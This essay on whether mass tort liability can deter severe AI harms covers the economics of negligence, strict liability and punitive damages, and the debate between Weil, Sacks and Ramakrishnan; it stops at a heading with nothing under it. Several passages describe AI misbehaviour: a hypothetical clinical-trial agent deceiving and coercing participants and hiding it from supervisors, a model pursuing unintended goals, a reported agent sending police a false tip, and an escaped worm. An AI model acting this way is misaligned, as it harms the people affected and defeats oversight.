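# What the mass tort record says about liability as a deterrent for severe AI harms

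## How liability is meant to deter, and what a mass tort is

A tort is an act or omission that harms someone in a way the law will remedy, usually with money. A mass tort is a body of civil claims by many people injured by the same product, substance or event. Asbestos, tobacco and prescription opioids each led to one in the United States, as did many other drugs, implants and chemicals. American tort law is mostly state law, which judges built up case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate the injured, to deter harmful conduct and to punish wrongdoers.

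The economic case for a liability system rests mainly on deterrence. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, points out that insurance could compensate victims far more cheaply. By the estimates he cites, lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. He reasons that if the threat of paying made nobody more careful, society would do better to replace the liability system with insurance.

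Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same threat of liability. American regulators check little of what these companies do before they release a model. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will largely govern the field until that changes. Mass torts are the fullest record of how tort law affects large companies.

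### From an injury to a bill

A company pays nothing until somebody is hurt, connects the injury to the company and sues. The usual ground is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which in practice usually means that the company could have anticipated the injury. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are also reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses such as lost revenue. After a cyberattack that shut thousands of businesses but injured nobody, this reluctance could leave many of them without compensation.

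Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities. Shavell's example is the use of explosives. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, who wants AI developers to pay for the harm they cause, gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless, but still has to prove injury and cause.

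Product liability, the rules that make manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from defective products, mixes strict liability with negligence. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces this mix to a change in the claims plaintiffs brought. Mid-century courts were thinking of manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode, and they held the seller liable however careful the factory had been. Later plaintiffs sued over products made exactly as intended, arguing that the design was dangerous or that the maker should have warned of a hidden risk. For design claims, most courts now weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, and for warnings they ask what was reasonable, so much of "strict" product liability is close to negligence. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In the litigation over social media and adolescents,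 a California state court held that the platforms were not products, while a federal judge in the same state treated features such as endless feeds as products.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss, including pain and suffering. For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter, though statutes and the Constitution limit the amount. Most claims instead end in a settlement, in which the company pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff gives up the claim. The sum depends on how both sides think a jury would have decided the case. The company pays its own lawyers whether a case settles or goes to trial.

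### How courts handle thousands of claims together

The best-known device for combining many claims is the class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone in a defined group. LawShelf's *Settlement and Trials of Mass Torts* explains that a judge must approve any settlement and that members can object or opt out. Class actions fit cases in which everyone suffered the same loss in the same way. Personal injuries vary with dose, illness and medical history, and in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide asbestos class settlement, partly to protect the rights of individual claimants. Mass tort settlements today typically involve no court-certified class.

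Most mass tort cases go through multidistrict litigation, or MDL, which Congress created in 1968. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407, a panel of seven federal judges can send lawsuits from different federal districts that share questions of fact to one judge for everything before trial. That judge oversees the exchange of documents and the questioning of witnesses, and decides whether the plaintiffs' scientific experts used sound enough methods to testify. A single ruling on the experts can decide thousands of cases. Most cases settle, and any that remain go back to their original courts for trial.

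*Managing MDLs* (Engstrom, Holland-Stergar and Foulkes, 2025) puts the share of federal civil cases in multidistrict litigation (MDL) at about 1% in 1991 and at least 65% by 2025. On August 3, 2026, 162 MDLs held 205,540 pending actions, and 21 of them held 94% of the total (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *MDL Statistics Report*, 2026). Claims over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder made up a third of all pending actions. The litigation over 3M's earplugs had taken in 391,225 actions and had two left. No docket on the August list concerns injuries from a general-purpose AI model. The closest is the social media litigation, with 3,137 pending actions. Individual suits over AI injuries have begun, several of them over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged.

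Once the cases are in one place, the judge and the lawyers choose a handful to try before juries. The verdicts in these test trials, called bellwethers, bind only the parties to each trial, but both sides use them to estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

Mass torts usually end in a global settlement, a deal meant to resolve all or nearly all of the claims at once. *Mass Tort Remedies and the Puzzle of the Disappearing Defendant*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, sets out the standard terms. The company agrees to a maximum lump sum. It can walk away if too few claimants sign up, and it often pays less if some stay out. The plaintiffs' lawyers, or a neutral outsider appointed by them or by the agreement, decide how much to offer each claimant without the company's involvement, and any claimant may refuse. The company gets closure at a known price. In the opioid litigation, the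 total price across all defendants had reached nearly $57 billion by May 2025. Judge Dan Polster, who oversees that litigation, said at the first hearing that the other branches of government "have punted".

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence depends less on the settlement than on what the company expected years earlier, when it was deciding how careful to be. In Shavell's model of that decision, a company spends an amount *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that must pay *h* whenever the accident happens faces the same sum as its own cost, so it chooses that level of care without any official having to work out what it is. Economists say the company internalises the harm, meaning it bears a cost that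 would otherwise fall on others.

Suppose a company can spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take it. A company that expects to pay for only half will not, because the precaution would save it only $25 million, even though society would be $20 million better off. In this example, a company will not take the precaution if it expects to pay for less than 60% of the harm.

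This is the calculation under strict liability. Negligence can deter better. Under the test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, as this one does. A company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it avoids its whole expected liability, which is $100 million for a company that pays in full and $50 million for one that pays half. Both would spend the $30 million. Ramakrishnan makes a related point when he argues that negligence probably gives better incentives than strict liability to a company at risk of insolvency. But the advantage depends on the court identifying the missing precaution, and it shrinks if victims must prove that this precaution would have prevented the accident. A company that skipped it would then be liable only for the extra half a percentage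 point of risk, so the company that pays half would again save only $25 million by taking the precaution, less than the $30 million it costs.

Under negligence, victims bear the risk that remains after the company has spent its $30 million, which is a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion accident, or an expected loss of $50 million. If the project would earn $60 million before these costs, a company under strict liability would face $80 million in costs and drop it, while a company under negligence would spend $30 million and go ahead. Shavell shows more generally that negligence can lead to the right amount of care but too much of the dangerous activity. He expects the same problem with anything courts find hard to judge, such as research and development.

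Injurers sometimes escape liability, but in the model, a court can correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the company has to pay. With an even chance of escape, a $20 billion award for the $10 billion accident restores the full $50 million saving. This is the economist's argument for punitive damages, but juries set those awards largely by how outrageous the conduct looks, as Ramakrishnan observes, and hardly consider the odds of escape.

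The model works only if several conditions hold together. The company has to foresee the harm. If its engineers believe the risk is 0.1% and that the precaution would halve it, the expected saving looks like $5 million, and nobody approves the spending. Liability may even make companies less likely to foresee harm, because Ramakrishnan expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing their own risks. The company also has to expect that victims will sue and win, and that the payment will cover the full loss. Finally, it must be able to pay. A company with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, whatever the court awards, so it has the same incentive as the company that expects to pay only half the loss. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award.

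The last condition is that the people who decide on precautions care about a payment that may fall on shareholders long after those people have left. Even directors who want their firm to take care may not get it, because firms control their employees imperfectly. Shavell lists this among the reasons courts still find negligence.

Small shortfalls in the chance and size of a payout compound. An 80% chance of losing in court and an expectation of paying 70% of the loss are each close to what the model requires, but multiplied together they give an expected payment of 56% of the loss, which is below the break-even point. Whether real executives reason in anything like this way is a separate empirical question.

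### Catastrophic and diffuse harm

Catastrophic harms strain some of these conditions far more than other harms do. A catastrophic harm is a single event or linked series of events that causes mass deaths or billions of dollars in losses. For AI, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists cyberattacks, the misuse of models to make biological weapons, and loss of human control. Victims of such an event would know that they had been hurt, and many would have lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. But the loss may exceed everything the company owns. Developers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. And an executive who ignores a 1% risk has a 99% chance of facing no consequences, because the catastrophe will not happen.

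Diffuse harm is harm spread over many people or long periods, so that each victim's loss is small or hard to trace. The company can often pay for such harm, but few people force it to. In Shavell's extreme case, a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent an otherwise certain injury, but the injury is smaller than the cost of suing, so nobody sues and the company does nothing. Suppose a financial chatbot costs ten million users $50 each. The total loss is $500 million, but no single user would hire a lawyer over $50. An MDL would not help, because it gathers suits that people have already filed. A class action might, if the court were willing to hear a claim for financial loss alone.

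The other obstacle is tracing harm to its cause. When cancers appear near a polluting factory, the owner is liable only for those the pollution caused, and a tumour seldom shows what caused it. A company that knows this can expect to pay for only a fraction of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

The mass tort record contains much more about diffuse harm than about sudden disasters. The largest dockets of August 2026 are nearly all about drugs, implants, chemicals and consumer products that injured people one by one over years. Sudden disasters are few, though they include the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which led to 6,158 actions. The opioid epidemic is both catastrophic and diffuse. It has killed close to a million Americans, but one overdose at a time over more than two decades, and a family that sued would have had to connect a particular death to a particular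 company's pills.

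## The case for liability as the main check on AI developers

Supporters of liability as the main check on AI developers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, and he wants courts and legislatures to change tort law so that developers pay for that risk. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks such fears are overblown. He argues that existing law gives developers enough reason to be careful, so they do not need a government approval process.

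### A cost that falls on other people

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the central problem with frontier AI is that developers do not bear the cost of the risks they create for people who have no dealings with them. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gave the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company expects to gain $50 billion and can lose no more than it has. If each of the world's eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the risk has an expected cost to the world of $80 billion, without counting future generations. The company will take the bet, but everyone else should want it not to, unless the product is worth far more to its users than the company earns from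 it.

Economists often recommend taxing such costs, and Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax each ton, but a flood victim cannot trace the flood to any one emitter. With AI, Weil expects that victims will usually be able to name the system that harmed them, but that there will be no obvious unit to tax, because two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

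Weil's other main argument is that liability requires less knowledge from the government than safety rules do. A regulator who writes rules has to know how large the risks are and which precautions reduce them. But nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, he notes, and developers understand their own systems better than an agency could. If developers expect to pay for whatever goes wrong, the government does not have to choose the precautions. Developers have a reason to look for new ones, and to hold a model back for six months if better tools for inspecting it are on the way. Weil also hopes liability would strengthen the cautious people inside these companies, who could then argue for delay on financial as well as moral grounds.

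### Strict liability for training and deployment

Weil doubts that negligence law can do this, because courts examine only a narrow part of a defendant's conduct. If a driver in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether AI developers skipped a standard test, not whether they should have released the model at all. In his example, OpenAI does all the usual testing, but someone bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Product liability would add little, since a plaintiff claiming a design defect generally has to show a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury.

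He therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying powerful, poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a tiger. Developers would be strictly liable for foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. When several companies contribute to one system, such as by training, adapting or selling a model, a court would decide which of them had done something abnormally dangerous and judge the others by the ordinary negligence standard.

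Under this rule developers would bear the risk that remains after they have taken every reasonable precaution, which they can ignore under negligence in Shavell's model. Weil argues that this would slow innovation only where the expected harm approaches the benefits. Developers could pass the cost on to customers, who would pay it if the product were worth it. If AI also benefits people who do not pay for it, he would have governments subsidise those uses directly.

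### Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

Strict liability does little to deter the largest risks. A developer whose accident killed a million people would be unable to pay the damages, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at the value regulators assign to a life.

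Weil proposes making developers pay for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that look like near misses. In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

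Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that, when the company deployed the system, there was a 0.2% chance that it would cause a catastrophe too large to compensate, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so the jury adds that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

Suppose the company could have halved the risk of catastrophe by delaying deployment. With ordinary damages alone, that reduction is worth nothing to it. If it expects a $2 billion award, and halving the risk would halve the award, the reduction is worth $1 billion, and it should accept any delay that costs less. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil describes the goal as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

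But $2 billion is the right award only if the company was certain to face such a case. If only one in ten deployments with this level of risk leads to a smaller harm and a successful lawsuit, the company expects to pay $200 million. The court would have to raise the award to $20 billion to make up the difference. This is the 1/*q* correction from Shavell's model, and the result is twice what Weil says insurers will cover. He describes the same limit in terms of "warning shots", meaning harms small enough to pay for that reveal a much larger danger. Courts can use punitive damages to charge for harms up to the largest insurable loss multiplied by the number of warning shots per catastrophe. If the most anyone can insure is $10 billion, the ceiling is $10 trillion with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe and $100 billion with ten.

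The participants in the example would receive 200 times what they lost, on top of compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests that legislatures divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund and require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

Nobody knows how to arrive at the 0.2%. Weil concedes that this is a formidable problem, but he thinks regulators have it too. To decide how strict to be, they must judge the size of a risk before anything has gone wrong, while a jury at least knows how the system failed. He adds that juries need not be right in every case, as long as their estimates are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

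This answers the objection that regulators would know better, but it makes the award depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. Lowering that estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% cuts the award from $2 billion to $200 million, and the experts who would testify disagree about catastrophic risk by more than a factor of ten. A regulator who requires a safety test also has to think the risk is serious, but does not have to assign it a dollar value.

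### What would have to change in the law

Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability for frontier AI without departing far from existing law. He does not expect them to do so as things stand, because they would first have to accept that AI is as dangerous as he believes.

Punitive damages are a much bigger step. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI system could prove, and courts are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the harm. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Decades ago Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, urged courts to set punitive damages by the 1/*q* rule. Weil told Filan that courts did not take that advice either, even though Shavell and Polinsky are "much more prestigious people than I am".

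State legislatures could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks clear notice in a statute might also satisfy the constitutional concern about surprising defendants. He adds that a legislature can tell developers what they will owe before they build anything, while a court must wait for a case before it can announce a rule. But he concedes that statutes making it easier to sue almost never pass, and that many of the state legislators he talks to are afraid of crossing the technology companies. He hopes that a frightened public will one day push legislators to consider banning or pausing AI development, and that making developers pay will then look like the moderate choice.

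Other doctrines would also limit liability. A court could find no liability because nobody foresaw the particular way a system misbehaved. The law also undervalues death. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil notes that this rule, applied literally, would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero.

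### Hiding the small failures

Developers who faced billions in damages for small incidents would try hard to prevent them, but might do nothing about the larger danger. Weil raised this objection himself. He describes a company that tests a new model and finds signs that the model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The company could cheaply train away the behaviour it noticed, which would almost certainly leave the underlying fault in place. It could also go to the expense of retraining the model from an earlier stage or waiting for better safety methods. If the cheaper fix prevents lawsuits, liability gives the company a reason to choose it.

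He replies that courts should ask how far the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and increase the award accordingly. A company would then owe the most for failures that it could prevent only by making the system safer in general.

The adjustment reduces the reward for the cheap fix, but it does not make the company pay for the danger that remains. When a patch can prevent the small harm without reducing the large risk, the formula produces a small award, so the company has little reason to reduce the large risk. If the patches work well enough, nobody is hurt and no court applies the formula. Weil told Filan that he still worries about this kind of failure. If warning shots are rare, Weil says, governments may need to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

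Some warning shots have already happened, though not the kind that lead to lawsuits. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in State Department visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, so officials never processed them, and the police treated the tip as spam. Anthropic learned of both incidents only when it later reviewed its logs, and it told the authorities months after they happened. The agent acted in ways nobody wanted, but neither incident seems to have harmed anyone enough to justify a suit, and no outsider could have sued over something Anthropic itself had not noticed. Weil's scheme depends on failures that injure people and come to light but stop short of disaster.

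### Liability instead of approval

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to slow AI development. He asked the government to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could discuss how to do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote, in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument: product liability and market pressure already discipline these companies. Sacks also said that an antitrust waiver would let them "form a cartel".

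Sacks developed the point in a Bloomberg interview, reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He argued that making a product safe is a company's basic duty, and that companies should not offer to do it in exchange for an exemption from antitrust law or from liability. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that AI companies could face civil and even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor on the left, made a similar complaint in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She wrote that the companies were announcing that they would soon build illegally dangerous products while asking for their own regulator and immunity from the laws against collusion.

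An older argument for relying on lawsuits rather than agencies is that industries come to control the agencies that oversee them. Senator Josh Hawley made it at a 2023 hearing where Altman and the AI researcher Gary Marcus testified. Hawley proposed a law that would let anyone harmed by AI sue, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Marcus reports that Hawley now wants both liability and regulation, and accuses Sacks of treating a good case for liability as a case against regulation. Aviation is subject to both liability and regulation.

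In *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, Andy Kessler (2026) goes further than Sacks and argues that liability works better than regulation. He uses the example of self-driving cars. In 2024 BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany for "Level 3" systems, which let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both paused the rollout and went back to "Level 2", in which the driver has to keep watching. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced the real reason was liability. A court will probably blame the carmaker for a Level 3 crash and the driver for a Level 2 crash.

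If he is right about their motives, liability held the carmakers back after a regulator had let them go ahead. But by going back to Level 2, they also shifted the liability to their customers. An AI developer could do the same by requiring a person to supervise its agents and leaving that person liable for what the agents do. Whether this made anyone safer would depend on how well people supervise the agents.

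Sacks and Weil both favor lawsuits as a check on AI developers, but they disagree about regulation. Weil accepts safety rules as a supplement to liability and an approval process as a fallback. In 2024 he thought antitrust exemptions might be warranted to stop companies from racing one another, which is close to what Amodei later asked for and Sacks refused. Weil does share the fear that an approval process could displace liability, because judges sometimes read a regulatory scheme as overriding tort claims. His solution is a savings clause, a sentence in the statute that preserves the right to sue, so that Congress could require approval without giving up product liability.

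Sacks told Bloomberg that he would accept transparency requirements and genuinely independent audits. In October 2026 he wrote that some ideas in a safety bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The larger difference is over current law. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks describes the fear of AI as "becoming a panic", and he asks for no change in what developers owe. Weil thinks the same law would let a careful developer impose enormous risks without paying for them. Constantin notes that standalone software will count as a product under strict liability in the European Union from 9 December 2026, while American courts have not settled whether it is a product.

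### What the mass tort record should show

Sacks and Kessler's argument depends on existing law having worked. If they are right, companies that faced ordinary tort claims should have made their products safer or withdrawn them without waiting for a regulator, while most of the harm was still avoidable. Cases in which companies kept selling a product for decades after learning it was dangerous would count heavily against this view, because many of those companies were subject to product liability.

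Many such cases would be consistent with Weil's theory, since he already thinks existing law is too weak. He predicts that companies take more care when they expect to pay more for the harm they cause. They should become more careful when courts or legislatures make it easier to sue, and less careful when victims cannot trace their injuries or the company could not pay the damages anyway. The strongest evidence against his theory would be a company that had good reason to expect to pay for all the harm it caused and still skipped a cheap precaution. It would also count against the theory if companies facing large claims mostly spent their money on fighting victims or moving assets out of reach, since higher damages would then lead to more of that spending.

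The record can test his proposal for punitive damages only indirectly, because mass torts begin with people who have already been injured, and the awards he wants would be mostly for harm that never happened. The closest evidence is whether companies that paid large punitive awards for actual injuries went on to fix the whole danger or only the part they had been sued over.

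## The case that liability can only fill gaps left by regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared the two approaches on four factors: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and which system costs more to run. He concluded that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. He thought existing practice already broadly followed this division.

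### The four questions applied to frontier AI

Developers know more about their models than officials do, which Weil argues favours liability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect a wide gap in information and technical skill between AI companies and any agency that oversees them. But a developer can know more than an agency and still be wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a winner's curse, as in auctions where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Developers will disagree about how safe their models are, and the most optimistic will be the most eager to release, even if it is wrong. The threat of a lawsuit deters a developer only through its own estimate of the risk, whereas a required precaution also binds developers that underestimate it.

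A company's limited ability to pay is a strong argument for regulation. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last column below assumes that strict liability applies and that the company loses everything it owns if the accident happens.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected loss to the company |
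|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer picks the basic regime, though everyone else would want the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive regimes, because a company that took reasonable care may owe nothing. His numbers support this only for the advanced regime. With the basic regime, the developer expects to lose $50 million in court, so it would spend at most $50 million more to escape liability. The advanced regime costs an extra $40 million and may be worth it, but the comprehensive regime costs an extra $190 million, and the developer would rather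 risk bankruptcy. An agency could require the comprehensive regime, which a company with $5 billion can afford.

Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a company more reckless after a first disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment in a few years has little left to lose, so it may rush ahead with something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive. He calls this gambling for resurrection.

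Developers could also escape many lawsuits. One strength of liability, Shavell explains, is that victims usually notice an injury without the state's help, but victims of AI may not know whom to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal a bank login, the account holder may never learn that AI was involved. Other harms, such as interference in an election, injure nobody in a way that courts recognise. A victim who does sue needs expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many of the best-qualified people own shares in the labs or depend on them for access to models. He is less worried about proving causation, because courts have often relaxed the usual standard when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, most importantly in asbestos cases.

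Liability has a clear advantage in running costs, because courts act only after somebody has been hurt, while an agency also spends money overseeing companies that never hurt anyone. The advantage is probably small for frontier AI, since an agency would have only a handful of developers to watch.

### Using both

In September 2026, Marcus criticised Sacks on the grounds that a good case for liability is not a case against regulation. Shavell had already formalised that idea in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model, each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range of possible harms and how common each is, so it has to set one standard for every company. Liability lets companies fit their care to their own risks, but they take too little care because they may escape suit or lack the assets to cover the harm.

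Suppose the chance of an accident is one divided by the number of millions a company spends on care, so that spending $10 million leaves a 10% chance and $50 million leaves 2%. One developer's accident would do $100 million of harm and another's would do $4.9 billion. The total of precautions and expected harm is lowest if they spend $10 million and $70 million respectively. A regulator who knows both harm figures, but not which developer is which, would base a single standard on the average harm of $2.5 billion and require each to spend $50 million, which is too much for the first and too little for the second. If there is no regulator, and victims sue successfully a quarter of the time, the developers spend $5 million and $35 million. Under either system, precautions and expected harm total $200 million.

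With both systems in place, the regulator can lower the required minimum to $10 million. The safer developer meets it, the more dangerous one still spends $35 million for fear of lawsuits, and the total falls to $195 million. Shavell finds that using both methods usually works better than using either alone, and that the standard can then be laxer because liability provides some of the deterrence.

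The result does not hold when liability is too weak. If the more dangerous developer owns only $3.6 billion, the threat of a lawsuit leads it to spend just $30 million, and the regulator does better to go back to requiring $50 million from both developers. So Marcus is right in general, but in Shavell's model liability adds nothing to regulation when harms are far larger than a developer's assets.

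### A stopgap, then a supplement

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, and they give tort law a "subsidiary" role. Tort law is a stopgap until regulation arrives, and it already covers a good deal. In one of their examples, researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue for negligence without any new statute.

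Lawsuits would still be useful after Congress had acted. Courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks rules where inspectors cannot see may have to pay victims as well as fines. Following the rules does not normally protect a company from lawsuits, so it has a reason to do more than the rules require. Industry would also find it harder to capture the courts of fifty states than a single agency. But tort law develops slowly, because judges make new law only when cases reach judgment. That can take years or decades, and most cases settle first.

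Ramakrishnan's 2026 article describes what the stopgap should look like. He prefers negligence to the strict liability that Weil proposes, partly because AI benefits many people who never pay the developer. A developer that is liable for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit will hold back too much. Negligence also reaches conduct that product liability may miss, such as running a dangerous model inside the company or failing to protect it from theft. He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release agents that commit fraud and similar wrongs, even when the victim loses only money. He also proposes that courts let victims reach a jury by showing that a model malfunctioned badly, for instance by encouraging a suicide, without further proof that the developer was careless.

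He also disputes Weil's claim that negligence cannot apply to the decision whether to release a model at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

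Even so, he does not think tort law is enough. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and called for regulation that applies before any harm occurs. His reasons include insolvency and the effect of lawsuits on research into risk.

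### Why fear of lawsuits may discourage testing

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the public relies on those companies to discover new dangers. But a developer that looks for a danger and finds one creates evidence against itself. Its records help victims prove that the model causes that kind of harm, and they show that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. In other dangerous industries, regulators counter this disincentive to look by requiring tests or reports. California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, but Ramakrishnan sees nothing in AI comparable to the federal regimes for chemicals and cars.

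An example shows how this could stop a company from testing. Suppose a model may have a flaw that would do $100 million of harm and would cost $40 million to remove. If the developer never tests for it, victims have a 30% chance of winning, so the flaw would cost the company $30 million on average. If it tests, finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, victims have a 90% chance of winning and the jury doubles the award, for an expected cost of $180 million. A company that finds the flaw will therefore spend the $40 million to remove it. Because the company can foresee this, it has a reason not to test, since leaving the flaw undiscovered has an expected cost of $30 million instead of $40 million.

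Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability could make the problem worse, although van der Merwe and colleagues listed it as a possible fix in 2024. Victims would no longer have to prove fault, so evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more costly to the company, and juries would still give larger awards against a company that knew of the danger. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. If criminals use the published copy in a cyberattack, victims will struggle to show which model was involved, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs. Under both strict liability and negligence, the developer gains by choosing the release that is harder to trace, but under negligence it also risks a jury finding that choice careless.

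Failing to test can also be evidence of negligence, which weakens the argument. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. If skipping the test raised the victims' chances from 30% to 50%, the developer in the example would test. This incentive is much weaker for the unfamiliar dangers that worry Ramakrishnan most than for those outsiders already know about, because a jury is unlikely to blame a company for omitting a test that nobody else had thought of.

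Legislatures could strengthen developers' duty to investigate dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to investigate or disclose the danger or to hire independent evaluators. In a catastrophe, he would consider making officers and directors personally liable for such failures. But these penalties apply only after somebody has sued and won, so a developer could still expect to pay nothing for a danger that nobody traces to it. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough.

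Another option is to protect companies that investigate. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a statute could treat investigation as evidence of reasonable care. A stronger version would keep test results out of court altogether. The company in the example would then lose nothing by testing, but if it found the flaw, leaving it in would still cost $30 million on average, while removing it would cost $40 million. Protection would therefore have to come with a duty to publish the results or fix the problem.

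Nobody has measured how much this affects AI developers. Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and from the history of toxic substances, and he accepts that these companies do not act purely from self-interest. Anthropic did tell the authorities about its agent's false police tip, though the tip gave nobody much reason to sue.

### Weil's reply

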